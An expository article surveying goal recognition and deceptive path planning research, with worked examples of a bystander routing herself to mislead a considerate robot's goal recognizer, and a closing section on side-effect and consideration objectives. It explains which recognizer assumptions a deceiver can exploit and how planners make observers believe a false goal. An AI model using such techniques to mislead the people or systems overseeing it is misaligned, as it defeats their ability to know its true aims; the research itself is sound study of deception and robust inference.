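# Deceptive path planning against agents that infer goals and protect other people's options

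## Background: how an observer infers a goal from a route

Goal recognition means working out what someone is trying to do from what they have done so far. Deceptive path planning means choosing a route so that an observer cannot tell where it ends, or guesses wrong. Computer scientists have mostly studied the two with guards, spies and attackers in mind. But a robot designed to keep out of people's way also has to estimate where those people are going, and anyone who understands how it does so can mislead it.

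In this example, a hall is five cells wide and five deep. A woman enters at the middle of the south wall and is walking either to a gate (G) in the northwest corner or to a depot (D). She can reach the depot only through a corridor that runs three cells east from the northeast corner. The quickest way for a robot in the hall to do its job would leave it standing in that corridor. This would block the woman if she is going to the depot, but would not affect her if she is going to the gate.

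The robot is a considerate agent: it pursues its own task but also weighs how its actions affect the future options or welfare of others. The woman is a bystander, someone in the same environment, honest or not, whose options the robot may protect. Keeping the corridor clear in case she needs it is an act of option preservation. To judge whether she needs it, the robot uses a goal recognizer, which turns observed behaviour into probabilities over a list of candidate goals. A goal's posterior is its probability after the recognizer has taken her behaviour into account.

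Someone might mislead a recognizer to hide from an enemy. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) describes a convoy taking a VIP to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021), a delivery drone conceals its destination from possible attackers. Someone might also mislead a well-meaning observer to win a favour. A bystander bound for the gate may still want the corridor left open, perhaps because a friend will need it in ten minutes, and walking as if she were headed for the depot may be the easiest way to get that. This second motive is much less studied, though *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) mentions work in which an agent uses its guess about another's goal either to help or to hinder. The convoy is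 safe as long as the observer stays unsure, but the bystander needs the robot to take one particular false goal seriously enough to act on it.

### Planning in reverse

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compare recognition to planning in reverse, because a recognizer uses part of a plan to find the goal, while a planner uses the goal to find a plan. Recognition can therefore be done with ordinary planning software, without a library of stored plans to match against. People may infer goals in a similar way. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models human goal inference as planning run backwards by an observer who expects other people to pursue their goals in an approximately rational way.

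Ramírez and Geffner had tried a stricter version a year earlier. It kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it fitted the observations, so a little wandering could eliminate every goal at once. Their example is a walker on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations, who does reach one of them but by a route that is optimal for none. The 2010 method ranks the goals instead of discarding them. For each goal g it calls a planner twice and subtracts:

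Δ(g) = cost of the cheapest plan for g that fits the observations − cost of the cheapest plan for g that does not

Someone pursuing g would have good reason to act as observed if Δ is low or negative, but would be taking a detour if Δ is high.

Few route planners can compute the term on the right, because it requires searching for the best path that avoids doing what the walker did. Also in 2017, Masters and Sardina proved in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* that, for routes, the cheapest cost from start to goal can nearly always replace this term. The two versions differ only when every cheapest route to a goal contains the observations. For example, a walker who can move only along rows and columns might have three possible goals to the north, one of them directly ahead. If she walks straight north, the original formula gives the goal directly ahead a slightly higher probability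 (0.342 against 0.329 for each of the others in Masters and Sardina's run), because that is the only cheapest route to it. The simpler formula gives all three goals equal probability.

A corridor can produce an extreme form of this. If the only observation of the robot comes from a camera inside the corridor, no path to the depot avoids that observation, so the original formula has to subtract an infinite cost. In mazes one cell wide, Masters and Sardina's implementation of the original formula returned no probabilities, while the simpler formula gave an answer in milliseconds. On ordinary maps, the simpler formula matched the original exactly in the suboptimal cases they tabulated and took as little as a twelfth of the time.

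They then went a step further. Whatever the walker has spent so far, she has spent it no matter which goal she has in mind, so that amount cannot affect which goal comes out ahead. Dropping it leaves:

d(g) = cheapest cost from where she is now to g − cheapest cost from her start to g

The result is the negative of her progress towards g. If the recognizer did not subtract the cost from the start, it would rank the nearest goal highest.

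### From costs to probabilities

Ramírez and Geffner turn costs into probabilities with a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from physics in which likelihood falls exponentially as cost rises. Given a goal, they make the probability of the observed behaviour proportional to e^(−β × cost of the best plan that fits it), and the probability of not seeing that behaviour proportional to the same expression for the best plan that does not fit it. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the priors, which are the goals' probabilities before the walker moved. The positive number β represents how efficient the observer assumes the walker is. When β is large, even a small detour makes a goal much less likely.

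For a calculation by hand a plainer form is easier. With equal priors,

P(g) = e^(−β·d(g)) ÷ the sum of e^(−β·d(h)) over every goal h on the list

Savas and colleagues derive a formula of this form from different assumptions, using a softened measure of remaining cost that accounts for many routes, not just the best one.

In the hall, each step along a row or column costs 1 and β is 1. The bystander starts ten steps from the depot and six from the gate. She walks two cells north and then one cell east. She is now seven steps from the depot, so d(D) = 7 − 10 = −3, and five from the gate, so d(G) = 5 − 6 = −1. The exponentials are e³ ≈ 20.1 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, and the depot's posterior is 20.1 ÷ 22.8, or 0.88. The depot is more probable even though the gate is still nearer, because her walk brought her three steps closer to the depot and only one step closer to the gate.

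| Where she stands | Steps left to D | Steps left to G | d(D) | d(G) | Posterior of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At her start | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two cells north | 8 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Two north, one east | 7 | 5 | −3 | −1 | 0.88 |
| Two north, two east | 6 | 6 | −4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Two north, one west | 9 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 0.12 |
| At the gate | 8 | 0 | −2 | −6 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the walker goes north up the middle, which is an optimal start for either destination. An honest walker can therefore cover a good part of her route without revealing which one she is heading for. Early ties are common in larger problems too. Ramírez and Geffner tested a puzzle in which blocks had to spell one of 20 words. When the recognizer saw a tenth of the actions and used an optimal planner for its calculations, the true word was always among those ranked most likely, but on average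 six words tied for first. With half the actions visible, about two words tied.

The ranking is solid, but the figure of 0.88 depends on β and on the exact formula. Halving β lowers it to 0.73, and doubling β raises it to 0.98. Ramírez and Geffner's version first computes e^(−βΔ) ÷ (1 + e^(−βΔ)) for each goal, then scales the results to add up to one. With their cost differences, 0 for the depot and 2 for the gate, the depot gets 0.81. With the simplified values, −3 and −1, the same expression gives it only 0.57. Masters and Sardina noticed this flattening in their experiments and corrected it by adding a large constant to every cost difference, which restores the 0.88 in the hall. All of these versions put the depot first, but a robot programmed to clear the corridor once the depot reaches 0.8 would move under some of them and stay put under others.

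Ramírez and Geffner's underlying likelihood is a cruder approximation. It compares only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that does not, and ignores how many plans of each kind there are. In the hall, 15 shortest routes lead to the depot, and three of them begin north, north, east. A walker choosing among the 15 at random would start that way one time in five, but the formula gives a probability of one half.

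### Only the current place counts

Under the simplified formula, d(g) depends only on the start, the goal and the walker's current cell, not on the route she took to get there. Suppose the bystander walks to the gate and then back to the cell two north and one east of her start. She has taken eleven steps to reach a cell three steps away, but the depot's posterior there is still 0.88.

This makes honest surveillance easier, because the observer can work out the probabilities for every cell in advance, as a kind of heat map. In Masters and Sardina's airport example, staff who know where a traveller came in can estimate which boarding gate she wants from a single sighting, without following her through the terminal. A deceiver who knows the floor plan, the list of goals and her own starting point can draw the same map and see what the observer will conclude at every cell she might step on.

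The automatic recognizer also differs from common sense here. A human guard who sees someone reach the gate and leave again will probably rule the gate out. Masters and Sardina point out this difference when they discuss routes that pass through a decoy. The older formula, which includes the full history, doesn't help much. In the hall, it gives the depot 0.81 after the direct walk and 0.88 after the detour through the gate, but the ranking of the goals is the same in both cases.

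### Value and discounting

Work on agents that learn by trial and error usually replaces costs with rewards, which are numbers an agent receives for what it does. The value function gives the total reward an agent can expect to collect from each place onwards if it acts well. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the related Q-function, which gives the value of taking a particular action now and following a given policy afterwards.

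In the hall, if each step gives a reward of −1 and nothing else matters, the value of a cell to a walker heading for the depot is minus the number of steps she has left. Her value rises from −10 at the start to −7 after north, north, east. The 3 in the calculation above was therefore a gain in value, and the recognizer was in effect comparing how much her walk had raised the value for a depot-goer and for a gate-goer.

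Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the largest discounted total (Geffner, 2011, *Planning and Plan Recognition*). With a factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for arriving, the depot is worth 0.9^10, about 0.35, from the bystander's start, and the gate is worth 0.9^6, about 0.53. If the robot stands in the corridor and makes her wait ten steps, the depot's worth to her drops to 0.9^20, about 0.12, while the gate's does not change. A considerate agent can weigh this drop against its own reward.

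Discounting also weakens the result that the route to the current place does not matter. Liu and colleagues score each possible reward function by adding up how far each action so far fell short of the best one available, then apply the Boltzmann formula to the totals. Without discounting, the totals for a walker in the hall reduce to the same d(g) plus a term that all goals share. With discounting they do not, so the observer can reach different posteriors for two people on the same cell because they took different routes.

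### What the recognizer takes for granted

*What's the Context?*, a 2021 survey by Masters and Vered, identifies 20 assumptions that recognizers of this family frequently make, often without stating them. A few matter a good deal to anyone planning to deceive.

The recognizer works from a known list of goals. Suppose a bystander walks to a bench in the northeast corner of the hall, by the mouth of the corridor, to eat her lunch. The bench is not on the list, so the recognizer gives the depot a probability of 0.98, even though she is not trying to deceive anyone. Masters and Vered suggest, as an example for future research, a goal that is not on the list and that the observer has to infer. Newer recognizers often still use a closed list. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) defines the problem with a finite set of candidate goals, although its system learns from examples of real behaviour.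 A deceiver whose true destination is missing from the list hardly has to hide it, because the recognizer will always attribute some other goal to her.

Recognizers also usually start with equal priors. If the robot knew from experience that nine people in ten go to the gate, the walk north, north, east would raise the depot's probability only to 0.45. Savas and colleagues describe a uniform prior as typical for a single encounter and suggest building priors from past behaviour when encounters repeat. A deceiver can exploit such priors over several encounters by making a few honest trips to the depot, so that the observer later expects it to go there again.

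Language models have their own priors. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models a list of goals and part of a plan, and asked for the probability of each goal. An answer counted as correct if the true goal ranked first or tied for first. GPT-4o was correct in 44% of cases when it saw a tenth of the actions and in 45% when it saw all of them. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, improved from 47% to 79%, and a conventional method that checks off the actions each goal requires improved from 45% to 99%. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that some models stay anchored to their prior assumptions about the world. Acting out a false goal may do very little to deceive such a model unless the goal already looked likely.

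A standard recognizer also assumes that the walker takes a near-optimal route. Elhadad and colleagues describe a person who always walks to the grocery through a park to the north, although a route that begins by going east is just as short. When she sets out east one morning, a standard recognizer cannot tell whether she is going to the grocery or to work, but anyone who knows her habits would say work. In their tests on a small grid, with agents that had fixed preferences like hers, a recognizer built on ordinary reinforcement learning did little better than chance, while versions trained on demonstrations were nearly perfect. Assuming near-optimality also makes the observer easy to deceive, because it treats a deliberate detour as sincere evidence of the goal. A walker heading for the gate who takes the one step east adds only two steps to her trip, yet the observer then favors the depot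 by about seven to one. An observer can protect itself by assuming very little efficiency, but Savas and colleagues show that in the limit every goal stays equally likely, so the walker's route can neither mislead nor inform the observer.

Finally, the observer does not expect deceit. Masters and Vered find that the default is "keyhole" recognition, in which the walker is unaware of the observer or unaffected by it, and that most work assumes a single agent with nobody else present. Neither assumption fits the hall, where the bystander can see the robot and has something to gain from what it concludes. In 2021, Masters and Vered knew of no deceptive planner built on this kind of recognizer that faced a suspicious observer. Masters and Sardina defend the naive observer as reasonable for a first or only meeting, but concede that an observer who met the same deceiver repeatedly would probably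 adapt. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) makes the related criticism that classical recognizers treat each encounter separately. Some recognizers do respond to odd behaviour. The one that Masters and Sardina propose in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019) adjusts its confidence when a walker seems less rational than expected, whether she is deceptive or just erratic. A naive observer does not treat a strange route as evidence of deceit, so a deceiver need not make her detour look natural.

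## How a planner builds a deceptive route

A walker who knows what the observer will infer at every cell can search the map for a route along which the inference is wrong. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina treat this as a planning problem. Given a map, a start, a real goal, a list of possible goals and a model of the observer, the planner must find a path to the real goal that keeps the observer from identifying it. Masters and Sardina take their vocabulary from J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, two military strategists who held that a deceiver hides what is real and may also show something false.

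### Measuring how far a route deceives

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the real goal is more probable at that point than every other goal on the list. Any other step is deceptive, including one that leaves the real goal tied with another. Dissimulation (hiding the real) needs only a tie, while simulation (showing the false) requires a false goal to be more probable than the real one. While the bystander bound for the gate walks straight north through the hall, the gate and the depot each have a probability of 0.50, so she is dissimulating. When she steps east, the depot's probability rises to 0.88, and she is simulating.

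They measure a simulation's strength by subtracting the real goal's probability from that of the leading false goal. Her step east scores 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. They measure ambiguity with Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all goals are equally probable. Entropy is 1 bit when the two goals are tied and falls to 0.53 bits after the step east. The step therefore strengthens the simulation but reduces ambiguity, because the observer becomes more confident in the false goal. For the convoy with the VIP, simulation sends the assassin to the wrong place, while ambiguity forces the assassin's controller to guess, and the controller may guess correctly.

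With equal priors, every route begins with a deceptive step, because all the goals are equally likely at the start, and every route ends truthfully, because the observer sees where the walker stops. The last deceptive point falls somewhere in between, and after it the real goal remains the most likely one until the walker arrives. A planner wants that point to come as late as possible, but the number of steps before it is a poor measure of lateness. Masters and Sardina compare a path whose last deceptive point comes at step 312, with 200 steps still to go, and one where it comes at step 203, with 10 to go. The first path deceives for longer, but the second brings the walker much closer to the goal before the deception ends.

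They measure position by path completion instead:

path completion at a cell = cheapest cost from start to goal − cheapest cost from that cell to goal

This measure counts only how much of the necessary trip the walker has completed, so wandering, such as circling a decoy, doesn't increase it.

A late last deceptive point does not guarantee a good deception, since the observer may have judged the real goal most likely at several earlier steps. A path is strongly deceptive if it has no such truthful steps before its last deceptive point, and weakly deceptive if it has any.

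### The radius inside which deception fails

However cleverly she plans, there is a distance from the real goal within which every step is truthful. Let *a* be the cheapest cost from the start to the real goal, *b* the cheapest cost from the start to the false goal, and *c* the cheapest cost between the two goals. Take a point on a cheapest route between the goals, at a distance *r* from the real one and so *c − r* from the false one. The simplified cost-difference formula gives the goals equal probability when the walker has made equal progress towards both:

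r − a = (c − r) − b

2r = c + a − b

r = (c + a − b) ÷ 2

Leaving that route does not help her. If a cell is *x* steps from the real goal, the false goal must be at least *c − x* steps away, because otherwise there would be a shortcut between the goals through that cell. This assumes that a path takes the same number of steps in both directions. So whenever *x* is smaller than *r*, she has made more progress towards the real goal than towards the false one, and the observer ranks the real goal higher. If there are several false goals, the planner works out *r* for each and uses the smallest.

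Suppose both goals are ten steps from the start and eight steps from each other. Then *r* is (8 + 10 − 10) ÷ 2 = 4, so the walker can get at most six steps closer to her real goal before the observer settles on it. On an open grid, the goals might lie six rows north of her, with the real one four columns to the west and the false one four columns to the east. If she walks six steps north and then four west, she stays deceptive up to that limit and adds no steps to her trip. Going to the false goal first would take 18 steps and keep the observer wrong or undecided for 14 of them, but the last deceptive point would be the same cell.

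A false goal far from the start makes a better decoy, because the recognizer looks at progress and a walker can keep making progress towards a distant decoy for longer. With the other two costs unchanged, raising *b* to 16 shrinks the radius to 1, while lowering *b* to 4 increases it to 7.

In the hall, where the gate is the real goal, *a* is 6, *b* is 10 and *c* is 8, so the radius is 2. The tie is in the middle of the north wall, two steps from the gate. Other cells at the same distance can be truthful. For the cell two steps south of the gate, for example, the observer gives the gate a probability of 0.98. If a map has no cell at exactly the computed distance, the planner uses the nearest one further out.

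The radius depends only on which goal ranks first, so changing β does not affect it when the priors are equal, but making the priors unequal does. If the robot's prior reflected that nine people in ten go to the gate, the radius would grow to about 3.1 with β at 1. One step east would then no longer be enough to put the depot ahead, and the bystander would have to go all the way to the east wall.

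### Four strategies and their price

The planner can also use the formula to choose a cell to aim for. Masters and Sardina take the false goal that gives the smallest radius, then step back from the real goal towards that false goal until they reach a deceptive cell, which they call the target. They propose four ways to use this target.

In the *decoy-first* strategy, the agent takes an optimal route to the false goal and then continues to the real one, passing the target on the way. In the *direct* strategy, it takes an optimal route to the target and continues from there to the real goal. The direct strategy is the most efficient way to reach the latest possible last deceptive point, but some steps before that point may be truthful.

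The *leaning* strategy is meant to avoid those steps. Route-finding programs such as A* choose which cell to explore next by estimating the remaining cost. Masters and Sardina inflate that estimate wherever the real goal is nearer than the decoy, so the search leans towards the decoy's side of the map. The *pruned* strategy removes every truthful cell from the search and finds the lowest-cost route that stays deceptive all the way to the target.

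They tested these on 50 problems across two video-game maps, adding three extra candidate goals at random places in each problem. For every problem they planned a shortest path and the four deceptive ones, cut each path off at the radius, and ran Ramírez and Geffner's recognizer at intervals along what remained. The midpoint in the table is halfway along the remaining part, and the last column gives the result 99% of the way along it.

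| Strategy | Average cost of whole path | Deceptive at midpoint | Deceptive just before the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Decoy-first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Direct | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Leaning | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| Pruned | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Walking to the decoy first made the trip 74% longer than the shortest path. The pruned route was just as deceptive by this measure and only 15% longer. The leaning strategy did no better than the direct one it was meant to improve, though they differed by only two paths out of 50 at the midpoint. Pruning took about 700 times as long to compute as the next slowest strategy, because the program calculated the probabilities during the search. Preparing a heat map in advance would remove most of that delay.

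The two scores of 100% were almost guaranteed, because the planner removed every truthful cell from the route and the test used almost the same recognizer as the planner. The 40% for shortest paths is more informative. Two in five walkers with no intent to deceive would still have left the observer undecided or wrong halfway along, so a misleading route is not proof of bad intent.

None of the four strategies lets the walker limit the route's length. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) criticise this in *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*, and also consider the last deceptive point too narrow a measure. They describe an alternative that scores every cell for deceptiveness and looks for the path with the highest total within a distance limit. But on an 11-by-11 grid, the version that maximised ambiguity looped near the start, where deceiving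 is easy, and was no longer deceptive over the last two-fifths of the stretch tested.

### Deception as a cost to minimise

Masters and Sardina's walker always ends up where she means to go. Savas and colleagues designed their planner for agents that may not, such as a delivery drone in the wind or a van in traffic. They use a Markov decision process, in which each action has some probability of leading to each possible next state. Their observer works much like the simpler recognizer, with a parameter for how much waste it expects.

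The planner charges the agent for each step according to what the observer believes there. For exaggeration, their name for simulation, the charge is

1 + probability of the real goal − probability of the leading false goal

which runs from 0, when the observer is certain of a false goal, to 2, when it is certain of the real one. For ambiguity, the charge adds up the differences in probability between every pair of goals, counting each pair in both directions, and is zero when all goals are level.

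The two penalties lead to very different routes through the hall. The totals below use the simple recognizer with β = 1 and include every cell before the gate.

| Route to the gate | Steps | Exaggeration charge | Ambiguity charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, then north along the west wall | 6 | 10.62 | 9.24 |
| Straight north, then west | 6 | 6.76 | 1.52 |
| One column east, north, then west | 8 | 4.95 | 9.14 |
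| Along the east wall, then west | 10 | 4.42 | 14.21 |

A planner that minimises ambiguity penalties would send the bystander straight north, which adds no steps, while one that minimises exaggeration penalties would send her along the east wall, which adds four. The length of the route affects these planners' choices only because each extra step may bring another penalty.

Savas and colleagues find the best policy with linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. One set of constraints requires the agent to leave every state except the start and the goals as often as it enters it. Another requires it to reach its real goal with the highest probability the environment allows. The program minimises the total charge subject to these constraints.

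The agent could stay indefinitely in states that have no charge, so a second linear program finds the policy with the fewest expected steps among those that achieve the minimum charge. In each state, the agent chooses an action with probability equal to that action's share of the expected visits to the state. Because the method considers all policies at once, it cannot get stuck on a route that is better only than similar routes.

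Two settings shape the route. The first is a discount that makes penalties smaller in places far from the start, which encourages long detours. With a strong enough discount, the planner reproduced the decoy-first walk in one example. The second is how inefficient the observer expects the agent to be. When the observer expected an efficient agent, the planner could deceive it just by staying off the shortest routes to the real goal. When the observer expected more inefficiency, the agent had to go closer to the decoy, and beyond a certain level of expected inefficiency, the planner just took the shortest path.

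Savas and colleagues also tested their routes on 320 users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of a path on a 9-by-9 grid with two possible goals, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The path came from the researchers' own linear program, the decoy-first strategy, an older method that improves a route by small adjustments, or a shortest-path search. The linear program's route produced ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest path and twice as many as the adjustment method. Decoy-first did about as well as the linear program. Both misled people until halfway along the path, whereas the adjustment method revealed the goal after a quarter of it.

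In a second study, with 240 people and four possible goals, the linear program fooled significantly more people than decoy-first did. Masters and Sardina's rule picked a decoy so badly placed that the walk to it coincided with the shortest path to the real goal. The linear program had no significant advantage over the adjustment method on the first guess. But when participants also named their second most likely goal, those who had watched the linear program's route were more likely to leave the real goal out of both guesses. Each study used a single map with 20 people per condition, so the ratios may not carry over to other layouts. The direction of the result still suggests that routes designed to produce wrong results from a goal-inference formula can also fool people.

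The planner also accepts deadlines. On a model of Manhattan's streets with real traffic speeds, Savas and colleagues required the agent to have an 80% chance of arriving within a set time. With 40 minutes, the agent drove towards the decoy before turning to its real goal. With 30, it took the shortest route, so a bystander in a hurry may not have time to deceive.

### Hiding what an agent has learned to want

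Liu and colleagues' method doesn't use a map. Their learning agent hides its reward function, the rule that determines the reward it gets for its actions. The observer has a list of possible reward functions and tries to tell which one the agent is pursuing. The agent has already learned how valuable each action is under each of these functions (the Q-function). It needs nothing else, not even a model of the particular observer it faces.

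One of two proposed ways to choose actions is the *ambiguity* model. The agent considers only actions that bring it closer to its real reward, or at least no further away. For each one, it calculates how probable every reward function would look after that action, and it picks the action that leaves the probabilities most even. If it kept every false goal in the calculation to the end, it would zigzag between them. So it drops a false goal once heading there no longer makes sense, and adds it back if that changes.

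The *irrationality* model adds two scores. One measures how good an action is for the real reward, and the other measures how poorly the whole sequence of actions so far fits even the best-fitting reward function on the list. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance. At zero the agent is honest, and as the weight rises it takes more actions that make no sense for any goal.

Liu and colleagues compared these agents with an honest one on 40 grid layouts and 10 Pacman maps. They measured the lead of the most probable false reward function over the true one, averaged along the route. A positive number would mean that a false goal was ahead on average.

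| Agent | Average lead of a false goal |
|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 |
| Irrationality, weaker setting | −0.13 |
| Irrationality, stronger setting | −0.009 |

All three deceptive agents differed significantly from the honest one, but none of their averages is above zero, which means that on average they narrowed the true goal's lead without putting a false goal ahead. The stronger irrationality setting almost eliminated that lead, but its paths were sometimes more than four times as long as the honest ones. The ambiguity model had the shortest paths of the three.

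Next, 69 people who knew that the agent might be hiding its destination saw partial paths and guessed where it was going. After a quarter of the path, their guesses were close to random. The deceptive agents still misled them at the three-quarter mark, by which time the automatic recognizer, on average, rated the true goal above the others.

Early in the path, people also misjudged the honest agent, presumably because the warning made them expect it to feint. But they were slower than the algorithm to recognise an efficient route too, so it is hard to say how much of the error came from suspicion. Liu and colleagues note that the study covered only path planning and gave participants little incentive to be right. Still, the result suggests that observers told to expect lies may misread honest people.

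### Other tasks and teams

*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) extends deceptive planning beyond walking to stacking blocks and delivering packages. Some of its methods use landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan for a goal must make true at some point, such as holding a certain key. An agent can make a false goal look real by achieving that goal's landmarks.

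In the delivery problems, optimal plans had an average cost of 13.7, and a standard recognizer failed to rank the real goal first for 44% of the plan. Pursuing a false goal first raised the average cost to 21.3 and the failure rate to 90%. Moving first to a state that was not far from either the real goal or the goal nearest the start gave an average cost of 16 and a failure rate of 69%. Across all three types of problem, plans with higher costs tended to deceive more.

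Price and colleagues also dispute what counts as deception. If an action leaves the observer believing, correctly, that the real goal is one of several possibilities, they consider it essentially truthful. They call an action deceptive only if it is not part of any optimal plan for reaching the real goal from the current state. By that standard, the bystander who walks straight north and then west performs no deceptive actions, and the one who takes a single step east on her way north performs one.

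Teams can divide the work of deceiving. In *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022) plan for a group that wants to hide its final distribution across several locations. In a study with 320 participants, they found that people are biased towards guessing nearby goals, which a deceiver could exploit by choosing a nearby decoy.

In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026), agents plan only a few steps at a time. At each round the planner lists the short moves available, scores them for progress towards the real and false goals, and picks one at random, favouring those with better scores. Because it replans constantly, it can follow a false goal that moves. In one simulation, two agents shared 1,500 steps, with 450 set aside for deception, and the agent that needed fewer extra steps for a detour made the larger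 ones. In another, a pair of robots carrying a bar headed for one door before turning to a second, while another pair went straight to the first. If the planner has to consider every combination of moves, the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Fang and colleagues assume an observer that only watches. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* considers an observer that learns from earlier encounters.

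### When the observer is there to protect

All of these planners score a route by how poorly the observer knows the real goal, but the bystander in the hall cares whether the robot stays out of the corridor.

Suppose the robot picks its position once, after her third step, and leaves the corridor clear if the depot's posterior is at least 0.8. If she has walked straight north, the posterior is 0.50 and the robot blocks the corridor, even though her route could hardly be better by Masters and Sardina's measures, since it deceives as far as any route can and adds no steps. Going north, north, east raises the posterior to 0.88, so the robot leaves the corridor clear, but adds two steps. Heading for the east wall raises it to 0.98 but adds four steps, with no further benefit because 0.88 was already enough to keep the corridor clear.

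Simulation therefore matters more to her than ambiguity, but only until the robot is confident enough to act. Liu and colleagues' models would suit her poorly because they spread the observer's suspicion over many goals. Evidence on human observers also favours simulation. Earlier work on robot motion by Anca Dragan and colleagues found exaggerated routes more deceptive than ambiguous ones, so Savas and colleagues tested only exaggerated routes on people. If the robot were cautious enough to clear the corridor at even odds, it would do so for anyone who walked north, and she would have no reason to deceive it.

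The timing also differs. The convoy wants its last deceptive point as late as possible because the assassin can still be redirected, whereas the bystander can turn west as soon as the robot has committed itself.

Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, study an observer that can close parts of the map or make them harder to cross. It picks the intervention that should hinder the agent most, given where it thinks the agent is going. Their planner selects paths that give the observer little useful information for that choice. In grid simulations, it found routes that were easier to travel than those from planners designed for a passive observer or for the worst case, provided the intervention came during what they call the critical deception window. Their observer is hostile, but a robot that chooses where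 to stand so as to hinder a person least makes the same kind of choice with the opposite aim, and can be misled in the same way.

In *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018), Melkior Ornik and Ufuk Topcu let an agent's reward depend on what the observer believes as well as on what the agent does, which gives us a way to formalize the bystander's aim. In one of their examples, the agent is rewarded for reaching the goal if the adversary has guessed wrong and penalized if the adversary has guessed right. The bystander's reward would instead depend on the depot's posterior probability when the robot chooses its position, with a penalty subtracted for her extra steps.

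That makes her planning problem quite small. She marks the cells where the depot's posterior is at least 0.8, which in the hall means every cell east of the middle column. Then she looks for the shortest route to the gate that puts her on one of those cells when the robot decides. After that she can walk directly to the gate. If the robot kept reconsidering and could still move into the corridor later, she would have to stay on the east side until her friend had passed through, and the longer that took, the later she would reach the gate.

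## How a considerate agent turns beliefs about others into protection

For a robot to leave the corridor clear once the posterior probability that a stranger is heading for the depot reaches 0.8, its objective must give weight to whether the stranger can get there. Research on such objectives began with a different concern, that a machine given a single task may damage whatever its designers forgot to mention.

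The usual example of a side effect is a robot that knocks over a vase while carrying a box across a room, because nobody gave it a reward for leaving the vase alone. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty on side effects, meaning changes that the task doesn't require. If the penalty covers every change, the robot will also resist changes that other people make. A penalty on only irreversible changes fails whenever the task requires one. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot making an omelette. The robot loses its reward for reversibility when it breaks an egg, so setting the kitchen on fire adds no further penalty.

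### Keeping the robot's own future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues start from the idea that side effects matter because we may want the robot to do something else in the same place later. They therefore add a reward for how well it could carry out an unknown future task:

β × the average, over all possible goals g, of γ^(steps from here to g)

Here γ is the discount factor, so distant goals contribute less than near ones, and a goal the robot can no longer reach contributes nothing. Every state is a possible goal, and all are equally likely. The robot receives this reward in full when it finishes its task and a small fraction at each earlier step. The number β sets how much the future counts, and Krakovna and colleagues used the highest value that still let the robot complete its current task.

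The extra reward gives the robot a reason to interfere. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner. The robot takes the dish off the belt because it can't do any future task that involves sushi once the diner has eaten it. To prevent such interference, they compare the robot's effect with what would have happened if it had done nothing. In a world without chance events, each future task counts for the smaller of its value given how the robot left things and its value given how inaction would have left them.

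In small grid worlds, an agent with no extra reward broke the vase, got a box stuck in a corner, and did the same to both boxes in a two-box puzzle. Rewarding reversibility only kept the agent from breaking the vase. The future-task reward with the inaction comparison prevented all these side effects, and the agent left the sushi alone. The method was less reliable when a neural network's estimate replaced the exact calculation, and the agent then caused about one side effect for every two runs of the two-box puzzle.

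But these future tasks are all the robot's own. A tall robot that puts the salt on the top shelf can still reach it, so it has no reason to think of shorter people. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had already tried to take others into account in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* by having an agent imagine itself in another agent's position, but this works only if the two want at least some of the same things.

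### Rewarding an agent for what others can do next

In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) include other agents' prospects directly in the reward. They quote a 2016 remark by Dario Amodei and colleagues: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." On this view, change to the world matters only as a rough proxy for harm to others.

Their considerate agent acts first, and others use the same space after it has finished. At every step it receives α₁ times its own reward. At the last step it also receives

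γ × α₂ × F

where F measures how good the final state is for others. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set the weight on the agent's own reward and on other people's prospects. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, it ignores everyone else. With α₁ = 0, it ignores its own reward.

To calculate F, the agent needs a list of value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. The functions on the list can belong to different people, or they can represent different guesses about what one person wants. Alamdari and colleagues define F in three ways, where s₀ is the state at the start and s′ the state at the end:

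| Formula | F |
|---|---|
| Expected value | the sum of P(V) × V(s′) |
| Worst case | the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) above zero |
| No credit for improvement | the sum of P(V) × the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀) |

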